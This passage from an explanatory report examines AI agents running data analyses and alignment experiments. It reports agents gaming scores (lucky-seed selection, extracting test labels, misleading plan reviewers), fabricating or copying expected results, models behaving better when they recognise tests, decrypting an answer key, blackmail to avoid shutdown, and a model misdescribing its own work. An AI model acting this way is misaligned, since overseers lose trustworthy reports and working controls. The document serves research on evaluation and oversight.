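Bertran and colleagues tested what happens when the instructions openly ask for a particular result. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets: the red-card data, an experiment on how AI assistance affects programmers' speed, and American election surveys, which they used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that better match their stated ideology. They fixed in advance the quantity each agent had to estimate, so two agents couldn't disagree merely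 because they were measuring different things. Every agent ended by judging whether the data supported the hypothesis.

The instructions came in five versions. One was neutral, one suggested that the hypothesis was probably false, and one suggested that it was probably true. The other two told the agent to search for analyses that would support the hypothesis, and the last added heavy pressure to find them. Between the most sceptical version and the most confirmation-seeking one, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points on the television question and by 66 on the programming question. Most of the difference came from the instruction to search, as suggesting that the hypothesis was probably true rather than probably false made only a modest difference.

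An AI auditor then read the full transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results, and passed 3,303 of them (67%). It rejected 53% and 57% of the runs under the two confirmation-seeking versions, compared with 21–23% under the other three. Specification searching and overstated findings were common among the rejected runs. Removing these runs narrowed the gap in verdicts but did not close it.

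An auditor with the whole transcript could therefore catch some of the selection that a reviewer with a summary would miss. But the auditor still passed more than 40% of the runs whose instructions asked for a biased search. Those agents searched openly, so they probably left clearer traces than an agent that drifts towards a favoured answer over ten rounds would.

Another weakness is that the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of the runs by its own model and 48% of those by Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder. Qwen3 Coder may have done worse work, but the study doesn't rule out that the auditor was lenient towards analyses that resembled its own.

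Some bad analyses involved no p-hacking. In pilot runs, some agents made up their results. Others recalled the published answer to the red-card question from their training data and reported it without analysing the dataset.

### The same estimates with a different verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues returned to the immigration data with newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each agent carried out the whole study, from plan to written conclusion, 20 times under each of three sets of instructions.

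With neutral instructions, neither agent showed much sign of p-hacking. Claude Code ran about 53 specifications per attempt and Codex about 18, while a sample of the human teams had run about 16. About a fifth of Claude Code's estimates were significantly negative, so it could usually have found one to support the hypothesis. Yet it declared support in only 2 of 20 attempts, compared with 3 of 20 for Codex and 8 of 72 for the human teams. This is a better record than that of psychologists in the 1950s, who almost always reported significant results. However, the agents could search the web, and the published study that prompted the project had found no effect, so "not supported" may have been the expected answer.

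The second set of instructions told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. This changed some of their methods but not their average estimates. The number of verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, differences that chance could easily explain.

The third set of instructions told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code then declared support in 18 of its 20 attempts (90%), up from 10%. Its estimates barely changed. The share that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the same instructions, Codex's verdicts of support rose only from 3 to 5.

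In the honesty experiment, the equivalent would be an agent that still reports 405 corrections out of 500 but now concludes that the chatbot is safe to release. Someone who checked only the numbers would find nothing wrong with the report.

Alizadeh and colleagues think Claude Code's verdicts changed mainly because its plans less often included a rule for what would count as support. With neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans had such a rule, for instance that at least four of six estimates had to be significantly negative. With the instruction to favour the hypothesis, only 8 did. At least 10 of the 12 attempts without a rule concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

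Their own counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Of the 18 attempts that ended in support, at most 12 had no rule, so at least 6 of the 8 attempts with a rule also ended in support. With neutral instructions, none of the 11 attempts with a rule did. Some of the new rules were probably easier to satisfy, since the number of plans requiring a strict count of significant estimates fell from six to two. In three attempts the agent loosened its criteria, once by raising the p-value threshold to 0.10. A rule written in advance is therefore weak protection if the agent writes it after reading which answer it should favour.

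Knowing the expected answer can distort even routine work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) asked slightly older versions of both agents to rerun the code behind published papers. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and both agents recognised this every time when they had only the research files. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on the impossible tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't reproduce it. Claude Code's accuracy across all 221 tasks still rose from 93.4% to 94.5%, so the overall figure alone would have made giving it the paper look like an improvement.

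### Is a belief enough?

Samuel Asher and colleagues also studied whether Claude Code and Codex p-hack, using 640 sessions. Miao and colleagues summarise the result as similar to that of Bertran and colleagues, in that explicit prompting could push agents into inflated estimates, while hinting at the desired direction shifted estimates only modestly. The experiment by Miao and colleagues is therefore the exception, but it differed from the other two large experiments described above in several ways at once.

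| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6; GPT-5.4 as a check | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| Beliefs compared | Two opposing beliefs | Hypothesis probably false, or probably true | Hypothesis true, or no stated belief |
| Search | Ten compulsory rounds, with a reminder of the belief in each | No set rounds, up to an hour | No set rounds |
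| Main result compared | One specification chosen from 100 | Verdict on the hypothesis | Average of all specifications, and the verdict |
| Effect of belief alone | Large | Modest | None detectable |
| Effect of an instruction to favour the hypothesis | Not tested | Large | Large for Claude Code's verdicts, otherwise small |

The number of rounds seems the most important difference. The agents with opposing beliefs also got nearly identical results in their first round, so if Miao and colleagues had stopped there, they would have reported that beliefs hardly matter. The gap came from going back to the data repeatedly. But the instructions reminded the agents of their perspective before each round, and nobody has tested whether they would have drifted as far without the reminders.

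The results also depend on what the agents had to report. Miao and colleagues made each agent choose one specification, which let it select a favourable result. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged every specification that an agent ran. If an agent runs 53 specifications and bases its conclusion on the most favourable one, the average hardly changes, so their estimates were a poor test for selection. The agents' verdicts were a better test, but a stated belief did not clearly change those either. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared agents that had a belief with agents that had none, which should produce a smaller gap than comparing agents with opposing beliefs.

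The wording of the instructions may explain some of the rest. Miao and colleagues describe their instructions as giving agents only a belief, but those for the immigration question also told the agent to approach the analysis from that perspective and to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible. An agent could reasonably read that as permission to select among findings. Still, Bertran and colleagues told some of their agents to expect the data to confirm the hypothesis, and that had little effect, so the wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

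It is less clear how much freedom an agent needs before a belief can affect its results. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. Fixing the outcome and the measure of immigration did not remove the gap that Miao and colleagues found, perhaps because the agents could still choose the countries, years, controls and type of model, and try 100 combinations of them.

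Newer models may also be harder to steer, but there is no clear trend with age. Codex with GPT-5.5 barely responded even to an explicit instruction to favour the hypothesis, while Codex with GPT-5.4 had shown the gap in the ten-round experiment. But the two experiments used different instructions, and the oldest models, which Bertran and colleagues tested, responded only modestly to a belief. All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the exact figures may not hold for the agents that laboratories use now.

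One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. It would give the same model one round or ten, with or without reminders of its belief, and compare the average of all its results with the one it reported. At $1.68 a run, 40 agents in each of the four groups would cost no more than about $270. This matters for automated research because an agent trying to improve a method will normally work over many rounds, and its context will usually indicate which result its developers want.

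## What happened when AI agents ran alignment experiments?

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which AI agents ran alignment experiments. In both, the agents scored much higher than human researchers, and much of the improvement carried over to tests they had not seen. Some agents also gamed the scoring, in a few cases by p-hacking and in others by exploiting flaws in the setup that no statistical correction would have caught.

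### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The first study was about weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do, but nobody has such a system to practise on. Researchers instead use a small, weak model to stand in for the human teacher and a more capable model as the student. The teacher labels examples, making many mistakes, and the student learns from those labels. A student that merely copies its teacher will learn the mistakes too. The aim is to find a training method that lets the student use what it already knows to outperform its teacher.

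The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on the same test, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 60% has a PGR of 0, and one that gets 80% has a PGR of 1. A PGR of 0.97 means an accuracy of 60 + 0.97 × 20 = 79.4%, and a PGR of 0.23 means 64.6%.

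In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Each agent could write code and train models in its own workspace, and read the other agents' findings on a shared forum. The agents didn't have the correct labels for the training or test data, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, because agents without one soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress.

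Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, used the teacher's confidence and the strong model's own predictions to estimate the probability that each of the teacher's labels was wrong. It trained the student on the corrected labels, used the student to improve the corrections, and trained it again.

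The comparison was somewhat uneven. Two people working normal days for a week put in perhaps 110 hours in total, and they were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The result is still impressive, because $18,000 would not pay for many months of a researcher's time.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' best methods for the chat data on two other tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct and whether computer programs were. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double what the human-tuned methods achieved on coding. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained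 guesses, which were much poorer for code.

The mathematics and coding results are better evidence than the 0.97 on the chat test, because the agents had not used the mathematics and coding data to develop these two methods. The chat test was meant to be held out, but the agents got scores from it throughout their search, so those scores influenced the methods.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78, so the trial didn't test the one that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect they were partly to blame for the result, because they had tried only one simple way of getting the strong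 model's opinion, and those opinions were too weak to correct many labels. They also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

An alignment team that saw only the 0.97 might reasonably have expected a large gain on Claude Sonnet 4. But the team would have been guessing whether a result on a small research model holds for the larger one that the public will use, which is one of the questions in the honesty experiment. Dishonesty and selection weren't the problem here.

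### Shortcuts and lucky seeds

The agents found ways to cheat on their tasks, although Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make cheating difficult. For example, the researchers had balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't do well by assuming that programs for hard problems were wrong.

In the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. The programs in the coding data came from several AI models, and an agent worked out how to group the programs by the model that wrote them and which groups were right more often. Agents also wrote tests for the programs and ran them, which is an excellent way to check whether a program works but teaches us nothing about supervising a stronger model.

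Researchers usually look for such shortcuts by testing on data from a different source. Wen and colleagues tested on problems from another mathematics competition and on harder programming tasks, and the shortcuts still worked. The proposed solutions presumably came from the same sort of models as before, so the most common answer was still usually right. Brain-imaging laboratories that used the same faulty package could confirm each other's false clusters for a similar reason.

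The agents' other trick relied on luck. A number called the random seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples, so the same method with a different seed produces a slightly different model. Some agents trained many models that differed only in their seeds, submitted them all and kept the one with the best score. In the most extreme case, an agent used the best model to train the next generation of models and then picked the best seed again.

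Even if 20 models with different seeds are equally good, they will get different test questions wrong, so their scores will vary. If the standard deviation of their PGRs is 0.05 (one percentage point of accuracy in the example above), the best of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so it will look about 0.05 × 1.87 ≈ 0.09 better than a typical one. This advantage would disappear on new questions. With 100 seeds, the best would look about 0.125 better, so most of the apparent gain comes from the first few dozen tries.

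Seeds can also make a real difference. The winner is then a better model and keeps part of its advantage. But the method that produced it is no better, so someone who uses it once with a new seed should expect the average result.

Luck on this scale could easily explain why one of the agents' methods scored 0.97 and another 0.93, but not a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, which is about 15 standard deviations in this example. The scores are therefore good evidence that the agents greatly improved on the baseline, but not that the top-ranked method is the best.

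Some agents also obtained test labels from the scoring server. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they fixed some of the weaknesses, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of research. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries in which agents had gamed the task.

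### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave newer agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, a problem closer to everyday safety work. The agents had to retrain small open models to stop them misbehaving in ten specific ways. For each kind of misbehavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train a model for about 30 minutes, get its scores and try again.

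The study measured each failure on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much the new training closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. This is like PGR, with a perfect score as the ceiling. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these figures, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 43%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 32%. If the method doesn't improve the score on one benchmark, the overall score is zero.

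| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Raises a score instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
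| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The setup blocked most of the tricks from April. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and they never saw the test questions. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper about its method, which it could not change once the results were in. Another AI model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a more capable model.

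One benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge rates the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The retrained models did better than the originals on almost all the failures. Nobody had used Petri to choose these methods, so this is the most independent of the three checks, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge.

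Using several benchmarks was essential. One team of agents had a single prompt-injection benchmark to improve, and its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2% and −12%, meaning the model got worse on the second. Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. All three raised their score on it, but the average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero.

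Models could also score well on a single benchmark by refusing everything. On one jailbreak test, methods that failed a separate check because they made models refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for methods that passed. Similarly, a chatbot that contradicts every claim would do well in the honesty experiment.

It's less clear that the last part of the agents' search achieved much. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits, in which lower scores are safer, on methods from different places in the ranking. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases the mid-ranked method brought nearly all of the improvement, and on deception the winner did no better. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to settle the matter, and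 the researchers treat it as an open question. But these scores are what one would expect if the top of the ranking depended partly on luck or on peculiarities of the benchmarks.

In two longer runs, twelve agents at a time worked for a week on larger models and on ten kinds of failure at once. In the first run, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed scored 21.6, while the best rejected one scored 48.0. The winner passed the refusal check with no margin, and the winner of the second run passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. Masicampo and Lalande found p-values clustered just under 0.05 in psychology journals. Something similar can happen here without any agent cheating, because refusing more raises the safety score, so the highest-scoring submission that passes will tend to be right at the limit.

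### Comparison with human researchers

Anthropic also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and they could spend up to eight hours on an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

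The researchers never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and only the best one counted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the agents' score upwards and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

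For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages the ideas of six people, good and bad. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a fairer comparison and a much smaller difference. The two methods shared a central idea, training the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure.

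In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This time the agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The score is impressive for a weaker model working with about 2,400 training examples, but it doesn't show that the result was nearly as safe as the released model.

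Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They studied only failures that someone can already measure, and their benchmarks and audits are proxies for how a model behaves in use. Some dangerous failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. They did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also suggest that researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might have produced better ideas than the 28 they recruited.

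### How often do agents cheat?

An AI monitor read the August study's 1,601 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and found cheating attempts in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One of these agents described the scoring as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which made resubmitting rational. In ten cases an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that approved its plans (some did more than one of these). Only one attempt reached the top three of its ranking, and none became a method that the study reported.

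Elsewhere, cheating rates vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan published test results for 20 models in December 2026. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes the test, which put each model through 25 scenarios and ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A laboratory's choice of model could therefore change its automated researchers' cheating rate by a factor of nearly 80.

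The rate also depends on the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five OpenAI and Anthropic models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attempted to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in cybersecurity exercises. Asking the models about it afterwards was not much help, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to AISI.

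How closely people look for cheating may matter just as much. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 transcripts from a cybersecurity benchmark one by one and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs under ordinary instructions. Earlier audits had put the figure between 0.3% and 3.4%. The 2.4% in the August study includes only the cheating that one AI monitor recognised. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, and may well be right, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to mention plans to cheat in its reasoning.

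Cheating may also spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Anthropic's agents shared their findings on a forum in both studies, and the forum seems to have helped them. In a single trial on sycophancy, agents without it closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%. If cheating spreads through the same forum, a laboratory with a thousand agents could see almost no cheating for months and then a great deal at once, rather than cheating in a steady 2.4% of its experiments.

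### P-hacking, ritual or neither?

Resubmitting an unchanged model until it gets a lucky score and picking the best seed are both p-hacking. But ranking 150 different methods also rewards luck, even if every agent follows the rules. The 2.4% therefore measures how often agents broke the rules, but it isn't a good guide to how much selection inflated their scores. The hidden benchmarks and the audits are better for that.

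The shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data came from a flaw in the setup: the score was supposed to measure learning from a weak teacher, but the data allowed a student to do well without one. The shortcuts were not p-hacking, because an agent could have announced in advance that it would choose the most common answer, run the experiment once, and got the same high score. Another laboratory could also have replicated the result.

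These agents weren't following a ritual either, because they examined the data closely enough to find flaws that the researchers had missed, as a good scientist would. They then used the flaws to raise the score.

Other evidence counts against the idea that automation turns research into a routine. While developing the April study, Wen and colleagues tried giving agents a fixed workflow: propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick test, run the full training, analyse the results and repeat. These agents did worse than agents without a workflow. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents without a workflow first ran a small experiment to check it, while the workflow pushed the others into a full experiment. In the August study, the agents working on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty switched to a different kind of training partway through because it was working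 better.

The workflow comparison comes from development notes, and Wen and colleagues did not repeat it at full scale. They also judged the agents by their PGR, so the comparison suggests that agents use freedom well when trying to raise a score, but it is not evidence that they would question whether the score was worth raising.

The closest thing to a null ritual in either study was a check that the human researchers designed. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged a model's general abilities, which they measured with three benchmarks. A method failed only if the retrained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. On an instruction-following test with 200 questions, this check could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points.

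The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, in five cases by between 9.5 and 12 points. All ten still passed the check, which compared intervals. A standard significance test is stricter and would have flagged drops of more than about 8 or 9 points, so those five would probably have failed it. If the training did no harm and the ten results were independent, the chance that all ten scores would fall is about 1 in 1,000. The results weren't fully independent, because some used the same original model, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to luck.

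Chen and colleagues say in an appendix that their check can rule out a collapse in a model's abilities but can't show that those abilities are unchanged. Anthropic wrote in its public summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

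## How could a false safety result survive scrutiny?

A false safety result can survive scrutiny because the people who check it often don't check whether the test measured safety. Reviewers ask whether the conclusion follows from the scores, and other laboratories ask whether they get the same scores. Qualifications also tend to get lost between an experiment and the decision that relies on it. For example, the company's public summary of Anthropic's August study left out a qualification that was in the study's appendix.

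### From a bad proxy to a release decision

Suppose the training in the honesty experiment taught the chatbot to contradict everything. The proxy doesn't measure whether the chatbot agrees with users who are right, and every prompt contains a false claim, so contradiction scores well. An agent tries six sets of prompts and reports only the best score, 81%. A reviewer confirms the arithmetic, finds no errors in the code and approves the report. Another laboratory downloads the same prompts, gets 80% and announces a successful replication. Months later, someone preparing a safety assessment lists "honesty improved (replicated)" beside nine other favourable results, and the company releases a chatbot that tells patients their correct diagnoses are wrong.

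The false conclusion in this story came from the proxy and the prompts, which everyone afterwards took as given, and not from anyone lying. Picking the best of six prompt sets was bad practice, but it probably added only a few points, and the average of all six would have supported the same conclusion.

Researchers have documented most of these steps in real alignment work, though usually one at a time and usually because somebody caught the problem, so errors that nobody caught are missing from the record.

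### Training on something close to the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour out of Claude.

The researchers began with dilemmas much like the ones in the tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They collected about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, but did not use it. Training on the transcripts cut Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

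Training on such dilemmas made the problem look almost solved on these tests, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They saw the same thing in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

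In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on it produced the same improvement on the three tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on the audit. A team with only the three tests could not have told the two kinds of training apart.

The scores also depended on details with no obvious connection to ethics. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the fictional AI had a name other than Claude. An evaluator who always used the name Claude would have recorded less misbehavior without knowing why.

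Scrutiny worked in this case because Anthropic had an audit unlike the training data. The audit is still a finite list of scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues write that they cannot rule out dangerous behaviour it misses.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well whenever it notices a test and badly otherwise, it will pass every test it notices.

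Recent models often notice that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used tools for reading a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. Such cases appeared in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changes behaviour. Those 43% could be mostly harmless changes, or mostly cases of the model hiding what it would otherwise do.

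A small experiment on a sibling model suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53% in the previous version, Fable 5.1. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

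Suppose those two rates held generally, and the model recognised nine tests in ten. Its measured rate of cheating would be 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34%, or about 10%, while its true rate in unobserved use would be 34%. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 10%.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent ran into a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. All six behaved less safely in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was about. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but scores moved substantially in one direction when it was told the correct objective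 and in the other when it was told an incorrect one.

These findings may be compatible. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also mentioned what the benchmark measured, so it revealed part of the objective. The models were different too, and the same line didn't change Fable 5.1's behaviour, which suggests that sensitivity to it is new. Either way, a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests, because some behave better.

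*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 answers from each of six models with downloadable weights on an honesty benchmark. At least 93.9% of every model's answers contained no sign that the model recognised it was being tested, and most of the rest contained only weak or ambiguous signs. That is reassuring about those models on that benchmark, but it covers only what they wrote. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 often recognised tests and didn't always mention it.

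Evaluation awareness also seems to be spreading. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months. Better disguised tests may not be enough to reverse this, since *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* cites evidence that the ability emerges during training and isn't just a reaction to badly built tests.

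A model that recognises a test can also look up the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a benchmark of difficult web searches, sometimes worked out which benchmark it was and decrypted the answer key. Its score in those cases reflected a real skill, but not the web search ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

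Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as explaining that it left out the full results of the blackmail tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had clearly recognised all three scenarios, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative. This was the right decision, and Anthropic could make it because the recognition was visible in the model's output. If a later model recognises the same scenarios without any sign of it in the output, the developer may report its good score without questioning it.

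### Weak controls can mislead in either direction

Research on scheming has had trouble with experimental controls, but the best-known complaint is that it exaggerates the danger. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers, who had raised her like a child, took such moments as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for the same from his own chimpanzee, Nim, but when he recorded every session and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One "sentence" of 16 signs was a repeated demand for an orange. Terrace published his results in 1979, and funding for the field collapsed.

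Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the scheming literature. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. They concluded that governments should worry about models hiding their abilities, but a model that was just following instructions would do the same. Another study measured how often models cheated at chess, but it counted unexpected moves as cheating, and these may just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but they don't accept the general method.

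Researchers who do this work have conceded much of the point about controls but defend the value of a single striking case. If a developer claims that its model always follows the rules, one blackmail attempt refutes the claim, even if the scenario is contrived and there is no control group. Summerfield and colleagues reply that one case may be a fluke. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be a cheat or may have misjudged the ball, and only a record of many calls can settle which. One side is asking whether something can happen, and the other is asking how likely it is.

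A single bad transcript can refute the claim that a model always behaves safely, so single cases can be useful evidence of danger. Even a thousand good transcripts can't establish that claim, because the test may have been incapable of producing a bad one. Safety findings therefore need controls even more than findings of danger do. Summerfield and colleagues complain that the field has no clear theory of what would count as evidence of scheming. Without one, a report that a model does not scheme is also hard to interpret.

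Another objection is that catastrophe would be so harmful that researchers should accept weaker evidence of danger. Summerfield and colleagues answer that judging evidence by its consequences leads to groupthink. A developer can respect both concerns by acting on a small risk without overstating it. For example, it can delay a release because of a 5% chance of disaster and still report the chance as 5%.

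### What reviewers get to see

Even a sceptical reader can dismiss a correct warning. On a set of tests for cheating, peralice's group found that Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the runs for nearly every task, so it seemed remarkably honest. The automatic grader had flagged a few runs, but after skimming them peralice suspected bugs in the grader, because the model's description of its solutions looked fine. A closer look showed that the description was false. Its numbers differed slightly from those in the code, and the differences mattered.

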